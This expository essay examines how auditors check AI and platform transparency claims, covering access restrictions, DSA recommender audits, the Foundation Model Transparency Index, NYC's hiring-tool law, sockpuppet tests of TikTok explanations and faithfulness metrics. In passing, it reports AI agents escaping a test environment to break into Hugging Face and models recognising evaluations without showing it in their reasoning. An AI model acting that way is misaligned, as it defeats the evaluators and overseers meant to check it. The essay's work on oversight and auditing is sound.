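Companies usually object to deeper access because of trade secrets, security, privacy or cost. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable secret an auditor might ask for, but much smaller disclosures can also reveal secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who sees a language model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture. Cen and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of queries may be appropriate, since anyone could in theory reconstruct a model from unlimited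 queries. As for security, details of the lender's fraud filter would help fraudsters. Its training data raises privacy concerns because it consists of people's financial histories, which even European regulators may handle only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company would also have to pay people to build the interface, prepare the documents and answer the auditor's questions.

Casper and colleagues add a motive that companies are less likely to mention: an audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. The four usual objections are serious when an auditor asks for weights or training data, but much less convincing when the auditor asks to send a few thousand queries to a system that already responds to anyone who fills in a form.

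A research interface is the main technical remedy. The auditor sends her computations to the company's servers and receives the results, while the weights stay on the servers. It is hard to decide which results are safe to release. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They conclude that companies need a way to contest specific requests and have someone adjudicate the disputes. In another design, the company gives the auditor a mock model and mock data to write her tests on, then runs the tests on the real model and data. This protects secrets well, but she can't easily explore a surprising result because her mock model doesn't reproduce it.

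Newer proposals rely on protected hardware. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes combining such hardware with a standard interface for inspecting the model's computations and a controlled channel for releasing results, which limits how much an evaluator could extract. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient on very large computations before companies can use them routinely. Secure enclaves, one form of protected hardware, also require all parties to be online at the same time.

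A physical remedy is to let the auditor work with the full model in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent, employing over 300 inspectors to check nuclear facilities on site. Travel makes on-site audits expensive, and Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside legal backing, a company can enforce its security rules as firmly on visitors as on employees.

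An auditor working in the room also gets only the access its rules allow. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

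Legal remedies make auditors answerable for leaks. Financial auditors see highly sensitive records, and their contracts, training and professional standards bind them to secrecy. American law also restricts their conflicts of interest, and public bodies enforce the rules. AI auditing uses similar contracts but does not yet have an equivalent system of supervision. Evaluators who work for several AI companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues note. This risk is real but not unique to auditors. AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, who know far more, as Casper and colleagues observe.

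The auditor can also make refusal less attractive. Cen and Alur point out that a company gains by handing over as little as possible if the audit presumes compliance until the evidence disproves it, but has a reason to supply evidence if the audit presumes non-compliance. The lender's auditor could say at the start that she will report any criterion she can't test as "not demonstrated". The lender will want to avoid that result, even though it is different from a reported breach.

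### When the model belongs to someone else

Many lenders have no model to give an auditor, because they send each application to a provider and get back a risk estimate and a few reason codes. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) stress that deployed systems rarely consist of a single model and usually interact with outside data sources and other automated systems. For a lender, a credit bureau may supply the payment history, a data vendor the customer segment, a provider the risk model, and an AI company the language model that writes the letter. The auditor may have a contract with the lender but with none of these suppliers.

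The lender can give the auditor only the access it has bought. It can probably let her send applications through its own account, although the provider's licence may forbid systematic testing as a form of reverse engineering. It can show her the provider's manual, but not the weights, the training data or the method that generates the reason codes, because it has never seen them. The Austrian customer CK had a similar problem, because the credit agency held the explanation, not the phone operator.

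European law gives the lender only some of the information and access it needs. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, companies that supply components for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider gets. A deployer is entitled to instructions for use. The auditor can check whether these are complete, but needs more access to verify that they are accurate.

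The lender can best solve this before the purchase, by negotiating a contract that lets its auditor query the model, see version records and question the provider's engineers. A large bank may get such terms, but a small lender probably won't. Alternatively, the provider could commission one audit and share the report with all its customers. That would save everyone money, but the audit would cover only the model as sold, not the lender's cutoff, filters or letters. If neither option is available, the auditor should narrow her conclusion. She can confirm that the lender passed on the provider's reasons accurately, and state that she couldn't check whether those reasons are true.

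### Reconstructing an old decision

Even a company willing to give an auditor full access may be unable to establish why it refused someone. Suppose the lender refused the applicant in March, retrained its model in June, and is audited in September. The current model gives her an estimate of 9%, which would lead to approval. This doesn't show that the March refusal was an error or that its stated reason was false, because the auditor has tested a different model. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the applicant needs the March version.

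Besides an archived copy of the model, the auditor needs the thirty input values as they stood in March, since the credit bureau may have corrected its file, and the code that turned raw data into those inputs. She also needs the cutoff, any filters, and the settings of the explanation method. If the lender compares refused applicants with an average approved applicant and recalculates that average every month, the same model and application can produce a different principal reason in September. Some methods, such as LIME, generate altered records at random, so a rerun may not give the same reason unless the lender stored the random seed.

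Legal retention periods help only a little. Deployers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. American lenders must generally keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Disputes can last much longer, as CK's did. A lender could also keep every application form but overwrite the model each time it retrains.

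Vadlamani and colleagues include logging mechanisms among the things auditors should examine in a deployed system. An easy way to start is to pick twenty old refusals at random and ask the lender to reproduce each estimate exactly. If the lender can't, the auditor learns early that she can test the current system but not past decisions, which is itself worth reporting.

Hosted language models make this harder, because the supplier can change the model without the lender's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have seen providers switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers were overloaded, and update models partway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the version an evaluator receives a month before launch may differ too much from the one the public eventually uses. A lender can reduce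 the problem by paying for a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and recording its identifier with every letter. The auditor can send the same queries at the start and end of her work and compare the answers, but she may miss a small change because language models often vary their answers anyway.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence about access comes from outside tests of large AI models for dangerous capabilities. Audits of transparency or explainability are different, but they would face the same companies and many of the same objections. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and company practices, and found in January 2026 that external evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, with limited technical information that they often couldn't verify. Some could also read the model's chain of thought. In one case, OpenAI assured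 the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, xAI reported that the deepest access it had given outsiders was an interface to a model without safety training or filters, which Charnock and colleagues would still class as black-box access.

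Outside evaluators also get little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days, but the evaluators did different jobs, so the figures don't establish a trend.

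The code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They would keep black-box access for cases such as minor updates and low-risk models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, argues that outsiders now need white-box access because models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the argument is sound, since a tester who reads only outputs and reasoning text can't detect awareness that appears in neither. Work on the terms of access is under way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts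 and was part of a project that Google supported.

Auditors of these models have little law to rely on. The code of practice binds only the companies that sign it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report. Proposed US federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies.

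Access rights are stronger for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires them to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Article 40 of the Act also lets researchers ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For internal data, researchers must first apply to a national regulator, which for most of these platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, meet data security requirements and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data are necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU.

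The EU's Digital Services Act has so far given researchers very little access to platforms' internal data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the researcher Katrin Weller said in a September 2026 keynote that regulators had not yet approved any applications. She also recalled that platforms had opposed the rules by calling their data too sensitive for researchers, while regularly selling the same data to customers. The Act's wording may be part of the problem. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", which lets platforms offer aggregated, predefined datasets instead of the data researchers need. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a British taskforce also concluded that researchers still face significant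 barriers.

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). University researchers could then apply for internal data about ChatGPT, but an auditor could not if she were hired by a lender that uses OpenAI's models to write refusal letters, because she would have a commercial interest and would be studying one company's letters rather than a systemic risk.

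## Checking published disclosures for completeness and truth

Once the auditor has settled her access, she usually starts with what the lender has already published or handed over, such as the model's documentation, the privacy notice and the provider's instructions for use. She first checks that each document exists and covers the required items, which she can do at her desk. She then checks that it accurately describes the system now running, which requires seeing the system or at least watching what it does.

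The lender's documentation, for example, gives credit-bureau records as the only data source, although the model also uses the applicant's postcode. The documentation still meets the criterion "the documentation states the data sources", because it has a heading for data sources and some text under it. Even an auditor who compares the documentation with the system can miss the omission if she only checks that the credit-bureau records appear in the code that prepares the model's inputs. She finds it when she checks that each input in the code appears in the documentation. Financial auditors work in both directions for the same reason. Tracing the accounts to the receipts catches invented entries, and tracing the receipts to the accounts catches missing ones.

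Some statements are too vague to confirm or refute. If the documentation had read "data from trusted partners", nothing in the code could have disproved it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic completeness check in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. The Index has 100 indicators, each consisting of a question, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. There are 34 indicators on what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. One requires a company to disclose its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another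 the energy used in the final training run. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to submit transparency reports and scored 13 of those companies. Six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, did not prepare reports, so the team gathered their public information itself. An AI agent searched for documents the team might have overlooked, and the team reviewed everything the agent found.

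| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

The rise and fall of the average partly reflects changes in how the Index was compiled. Much of the 2024 rise came from a change of method that let companies publish new information in the reports they wrote for the Index, which they did for an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then added new topics and made several old questions stricter, so an answer that earned a point in 2024 might not earn one in 2025. Four low-scoring companies also joined. Without them the 2025 average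 would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent drop. Some of the rest comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the energy and computing power used to train its model in 2024 and no longer does. Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2025, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

A high score shows that a company has answered many questions in the required detail. The team works from public material and the companies' own reports, so it can check whether a company named five data sources, but not whether those were the five largest. Scores also depend on effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team about them scored considerably higher.

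The score also doesn't measure how much an outsider could find out. Anyone can download and examine the models of DeepSeek and Alibaba, yet these companies scored only 32 and 26. Every indicator counts the same, so a company with 95 points may lack the one item that a particular customer needs. A lender choosing a language model to write its refusal letters would learn little about the letters from the total score. The indicator closest to explaining an individual output covers only whether users can see intermediate text such as the model's chain of thought.

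Even so, the Index publishes its questions and the standard for a satisfactory answer, which many audits fail to do. A company that disagrees with its score can point to the indicator it disputes.

### Missing notices: New York City's hiring law

The Index can give a missing disclosure a zero because every company it scores has a foundation model. An auditor checking compliance with a legal duty to disclose often doesn't know whether the organisation had anything to disclose.

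New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias by race and sex within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, both less than 5%.

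The other 95% may or may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have one but consider its role too minor to count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing document is evidence of neither compliance nor a breach.

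The audits that were posted were probably unrepresentative too. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and 0.8 is a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Hiring tools may produce results that even, but it is at least as likely that employers with worse results stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't cover it, or didn't publish the audit.

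In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. People are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about, and those who tried may not have got through, because three quarters of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had also examined 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. These are only potential because the auditors, too, had to allow for tools outside the law's scope, but the gap between 1 and 17 suggests that the department had not checked carefully.

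A legislature could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to post either the audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Posting nothing would then be a breach, and an investigator could disprove a false statement. Similarly, when the lender leaves out an item that the AI Act requires only "where applicable", an auditor can ask for a written explanation of why the item doesn't apply, and test that explanation.

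### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

The annual audits of very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act provide the richest evidence on whether auditors can verify that a disclosure is true. Two of the Act's audited articles concern recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees.

Article 27 requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of these systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language". They must give at least the most important criteria for choosing what to show and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several versions of its feed must let users switch between them at any time through a "directly and easily accessible" control. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version that is not based on profiling, the automated use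 of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as her interests.

An auditor has to check both the published terms and the switch for changing the feed. Either can look complete and still mislead. The terms may list five parameters but omit a sixth that has the most influence on the feed, and the switch may do almost nothing.

The auditors mostly came from large accounting firms and brought their profession's methods with them. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, analysed the first-year reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. All four audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. It gives auditors five ways of gathering evidence:

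- **Inspection:** examining records, policies, settings or samples of code.
- **Observation:** watching someone else carry out a procedure.
- **Inquiry:** questioning people who know about the matter, usually managers.
- **Confirmation:** getting corroboration directly from a third party. The lender's auditor might ask the credit bureau which data it supplies.
- **Re-performance:** carrying out a procedure independently. A platform's auditor might turn profiling off in her own account and see what changes.

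An auditor who uses inspection and inquiry mostly learns how a system is supposed to work. Re-performance is the only one of the five methods that requires her to run the system herself.

Solarova and colleagues argue that the whole approach is unsuited to recommender systems because it shows the system at only one moment. An approval procedure for invoices that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data and the company keeps adjusting it. The problem is real, but they seem wrong to call it inherent in the method. An auditor using re-performance could repeat the same test every week for a year, and financial auditors routinely test a control on several dates when their opinion covers a period. Platform auditors could do the same if they were willing to pay for it or were required to.

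### Who defined the terms

The Act doesn't define "main parameters", "plain and intelligible" or "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the definitions in the first round of audit reports and found that platforms had often supplied their own.

| Term in the Act | Platforms' definitions |
|---|---|
| "Main parameters" | TikTok: "broad categories of signals". Snap: "primary factors determining output". Pinterest: close to the Act's wording. YouTube and X: none |
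| "Plain and intelligible language" | Pinterest: no acronyms or complex technical terms. TikTok: written for a general audience with varying technical skill |
| "Directly and easily accessible" | Facebook: "easy-to-find entry-points". Pinterest: a pop-up at first, then one click. Snap: available to "all users". TikTok: redacted |

The definitions used in an audit can decide its result before any test begins. If "main parameters" means broad categories of signals, a platform can write "your activity in the app", which is true of almost any recommender system. If the term also covers weights, the platform would have to write something like "a comment counts five times as much as a like", which an auditor could check against the code. Similarly, a switch six menus deep passes if it only has to be available to all users, but fails if they must be able to reach it in one click.

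Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that when the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of each article of the Digital Services Act into its report as the criterion and added management's definition where there was one. EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY wrote in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition inadequate. He objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the Act, when the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself.

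The firms have some defence. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits tell auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses, and accountants have reason to be cautious about giving legal opinions. Holznagel answers that the rules can only mean compatible metrics, such as how a platform counts response times. He seems to be right, because an auditor cannot assess compliance with a duty without deciding what it requires, and one who declines to interpret the law in practice adopts the client's interpretation.

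The result of an audit can depend on how the auditors define a single term. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova and colleagues report that Meta's auditors took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had stated. The audit would therefore count a twelve-year-old who had entered an adult's date of birth as an adult.

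### One duty, five tests

The auditors also tested the same duty in very different ways. Chapman compared what they did to check the controls over recommender systems:

| Platform | Auditor | Reported test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | How large the effect was, and whether it lasted |
| Facebook | EY | Reviewed the published description of the system and sample changes, and found the control in the interface | Whether using the control changes the feed |
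| Pinterest | EY | Read model documentation and code, and found that opting out of profiling affected the main parameters | Whether the live system behaves as the code suggests |
| Snap | EY | Took a sample of recommender systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies | Whether Snap's tests were any good |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned substantive tests but lacked the audit resources to do them | Anything those tests would have found |

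Chapman considers the YouTube test the strongest, and it is the only one in which the auditor clearly reports looking at what users would see. EY audited four of the five platforms and ran four different tests, so hiring the same firm for every platform would not have made the results comparable, although Chapman attributes much of the inconsistency to the choice of firm. Solarova and colleagues found the audits of Facebook and Instagram nearly identical in method and conclusions, which is not reassuring because the two services differ in their users and in how people use them.

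An audit test that checks only whether a feed without profiling is available may have missed a problem on Facebook and Instagram. Holznagel notes that campaign groups had criticised this option on the two platforms as "non-sticky", because the user's choice does not persist. The platforms' auditor did not mention the problem.

EY made one direct comparison of text and system, for YouTube. According to Holznagel, it inspected the documentation and code of the recommender systems and found that the main parameters matched those on YouTube's public transparency pages. This is the right kind of test, but YouTube had not defined "main parameters", and EY does not explain in the published report how it decided which of a system's many inputs counted as main ones. In the same report, EY declines to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. KPMG, for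 TikTok, and Deloitte, for LinkedIn, included similar statements. A firm that has tested one switch understandably does not want readers to think it has vouched for the entire algorithm. But a reader who sees a positive conclusion on Article 27 will assume that the auditor vouches for the description of how the system operates, and the disclaimer makes it unclear whether the auditor does.

KPMG reported that it could not determine whether using TikTok's controls had appropriately altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, because it lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube received a positive one even though its auditors had reported an influence without saying how large it was. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reach negative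 conclusions and those who make unsupported claims reach positive ones. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and TikTok may have kept worse records. Even so, the incentive is bad, because a platform does better if its auditor asks only questions that evidence from a single afternoon can answer.

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 obligations, citing European Commission investigations that might produce contrary evidence. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's obligations. FTI Consulting audited X's compliance with its duty to assess its risks despite an open investigation, and reported seeing no evidence of robust assessments. It also applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and published the benchmark it used.

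These comparisons use only the public versions of the reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and auditors may have done either more or less work than they recorded.

### Better results in the second year

The second round of reports appeared in late 2025, and the results looked better. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the share of obligations that received each kind of conclusion:

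| Conclusion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The figures come from KPMG, which sells these audits and audited TikTok in the first year. KPMG therefore has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement, though that is no reason to think the count is wrong, since the reports are public.

Few platforms passed overall. In the first year, only Wikipedia avoided negative conclusions. In the second, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and Stripchat a fully positive one. This is compatible with a 6% failure rate, because a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, and at that rate a platform with 50 obligations would fail three.

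Four services published audits for the first time, which could explain part of the rise in the share of positive conclusions, but not all of it. If each service had the same number of obligations and the older services' results had not changed, the share would have reached only about 77%, even if all four new services had perfect results. Something must have changed at the older services or in the way auditors judged them.

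Better compliance probably explains some of the change. Auditors who reach a negative conclusion must recommend fixes, and many of the Act's duties are procedural, such as sending a receipt to a person who reports illegal content. A company that knows it isn't sending receipts can start doing so within a year. The threat of enforcement by the Commission was also growing, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over the transparency of its advertising.

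But results can improve in the same way if a company and its auditor merely agree on what a term means. A platform may have been marked down in the first year for not defining "promptly", then passed in the second by writing a definition that describes what it already did. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion seem to be left out of the total. The published percentages would therefore also improve if an auditor moved a doubtful obligation from "negative" to "no conclusion".

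To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check, for every obligation that went from negative to positive at the same service, whether the product, the definition or the test had changed. The percentages don't show which of these changed. They are poor evidence that disclosures have become truer under the duties on recommender systems, where the terms are vague and the tests were weak.

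Definitions can also become stricter. Under the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, a user's stated age alone is no longer sufficient. The guidelines are not binding, but if auditors adopt them, a platform that passed an earlier audit could fail next year without having changed its practices.

### "You commented on similar videos"

Outside researchers have found a false disclosure by a method the accounting firms hardly used. TikTok used to offer users an explanation of why it had recommended a video. Solarova and colleagues report that it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

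The finding comes from Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They used automated accounts, known as sockpuppets, to record the videos TikTok recommended and any explanations it gave. According to Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, some accounts liked videos, some shared them, some followed creators, and some did none of these. Mousavi and colleagues then compared each explanation with the video's details and the account's behaviour. Their abstract gives the 34% figure as an example from one account that had made no comments, so later retellings that refer to accounts in the plural may overstate it. They also report that many explanations were incompatible with the accounts' behaviour, and that some reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, appeared every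 time.

The test works because the researchers already knew what the account had done. They didn't need to see inside TikTok's recommender system to know that an account with no comments can't have commented on similar videos. But the test can only expose explanations that contradict the account's behaviour. If the account had left comments, the same explanation would have matched its behaviour and might still have had nothing to do with why the video appeared. A platform could therefore pass the test by giving reasons that are true of the user but irrelevant to the recommendation.

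TikTok had removed the explanations by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote about them. A regulator checking whether the company had corrected the fault would have had none left to test.

### Testing with simulated accounts

Solarova and colleagues propose using such accounts much more widely, to complement conventional audits. The auditor starts with a question and designs user profiles and behaviour that could answer it. Bots or paid testers then follow this script on the platform for days or weeks while software records what the platform shows them. Finally, the auditor compares the records.

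To test compliance with Article 38, for example, an auditor could create two identical groups of accounts, have both watch cat videos for two weeks, and then turn profiling off in one group. If that group still gets as many cat videos as the other, the switch probably doesn't do what the platform claims. This test gives the auditor evidence of how the live system behaves over time, without relying on the platform's own documents.

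The timing of the comparison can change the result. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used simulated accounts to test how well users can steer TikTok's feed. The feed responded, and marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, though TikTok had made the option hard to find. But once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted content filled many of their feeds again. An auditor who compared the feed immediately before and after using the control, as EY did for YouTube, could have concluded that it worked. The paper also cautions that a measurable change may still be smaller than users expect.

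Simulated accounts also have serious problems. Mosnar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Beyond the Checkbox*, tried to repeat two earlier studies of TikTok in January and February 2025. The code for one study lacked essential parts, and the code for the other was no longer available. They ran pairs of new accounts, one a control and the other differing in a single respect, such as location or how long it watched certain videos. Each account was meant to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions. The work took about nine person-months.

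The first difficulty was that even accounts that behaved identically received different videos. The hashtags on two such accounts' videos had an average similarity of only 10%, down from 35% in one of the earlier studies. An auditor who sees two accounts receive different videos therefore can't conclude that her experiment caused the difference. She needs several identical accounts to measure how much feeds vary without it.

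TikTok also tries to keep bots out, with good reason, because propagandists use them too. It banned five of the accounts during the study and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up there. A platform could agree to leave an auditor's accounts alone, but it would need to know which accounts they were, and could then treat them better than everyone else's.

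TikTok may never have recorded some of the simulated behaviour. When the researchers used their data protection rights to request TikTok's records of the accounts, the viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary users who used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. If an audit found that likes had no influence on the feed, the reason may be that TikTok hadn't recorded them. This problem is less likely to affect the study of comments, because its accounts took no actions that TikTok could fail to record. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the mobile app, which is technically harder.

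The choice of measure can also change the finding. Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in the United States with accounts elsewhere. Location made a very large difference under a strict measure of shared hashtags. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they had a single hashtag in common or one hashtag contained another. Under that measure, American accounts were 80–90% similar to each other and still about 65% similar to most of the foreign ones. Results also go out of date. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in 2025 the strongest influence was how long an account watched.

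A well-run simulation can also fail to test what the law requires. Solarova and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a 20-day test of the ban on profiling minors for advertising. Accounts posing as teenagers and as young adults would share the same interests, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched those interests. If the teenage accounts did not see significantly fewer of them, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors. But a small study often fails to detect a real difference, so a compliant platform could fail because the auditor used too few accounts. A platform that only halved its profiling-based advertising to minors could pass, even though the Act bans it outright. Matching advertisements can also appear by chance or because they relate to the video on screen. A better design would compare teenage accounts that had shown an interest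 in, say, gaming with teenage accounts that had not, and would set in advance the largest difference that would count as none.

Behavioural tests cover only part of what an auditor has to check. She can use the feed alone to show that a stated parameter has no visible effect, or that an unstated factor has a large effect, but not to establish why the platform weights the parameters as it does. Article 27 also requires the platform to disclose those reasons, and she needs the design documents and the people who wrote them to check that part of the disclosure.

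The method is even harder to use on a lender. Anyone can open a TikTok account in a few minutes, but a simulated loan applicant needs an identity and a credit history, and an outsider who invents them may be committing fraud. An auditor working with the lender can instead send made-up applications to a test copy of the system. She could check the documentation by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the estimate changes, the statement that the model uses only credit-bureau records is false. If it doesn't, she still has to confirm that the test copy matches the model used on real applicants, and that postcodes make no difference for other kinds of applicant.

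## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

An auditor who submits two applications that differ only in postcode learns whether the postcode affects the estimate. She can similarly test the reason given in a refusal letter by changing some of the applicant's inputs and running the model again. Researchers have turned this idea into dozens of metrics that score explanations for faithfulness. These metrics can contradict each other even if the provider is honest and hasn't picked its explanations to suit the test.

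### How the measurement works

The auditor first chooses which model output to explain, such as the estimated probability of default. She then puts the explanation into a form she can test. She turns the reason "high debt" into a set of one or more inputs, while a SHAP explanation is already a list of numbers, one per input. Next she removes some inputs from the application, runs the model on the altered version, and records how much the output changes. She compares this change with the one she would expect from the explanation, and averages the results over many alterations or applicants.

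Shanklin and colleagues set out the formulas for three common metrics. Write s(x) for the model's score for applicant x, where a higher score means stronger support for refusal, and R for the inputs that the letter names. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the first two metrics in 2020, for models that classify text:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

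A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, meaning the inputs it names nearly reproduce the original score by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning the score falls without them.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to attributions rather than bare lists of reasons:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the list of amounts the auditor subtracts from the inputs. Multiplying each attribution by the matching amount and adding up the products gives φ·I, the drop in score that the attributions predict. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, so lower is better.

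### A worked example

Suppose a small model has three inputs (debts, missed payments and length of credit history) and an applicant has a poor value for each. To "remove" an input, the auditor replaces the applicant's value with that of a typical approved applicant. She gets these scores:

| Inputs left at the applicant's own values | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Debts | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0.3 |
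| Debts and credit history | 0.6 |
| Missed payments and credit history | 0.9 |

One possible letter gives "high debt" as the only reason, and another gives "missed payments".

| Reason in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Missed payments | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

High debt is the better reason by sufficiency, but missed payments is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. The applicant's debts alone raise the score most of the way to 0.9, but without them her missed payments and short credit history are enough to keep it there. If she got the first letter and paid off her debts, the model would be just as likely to refuse her.

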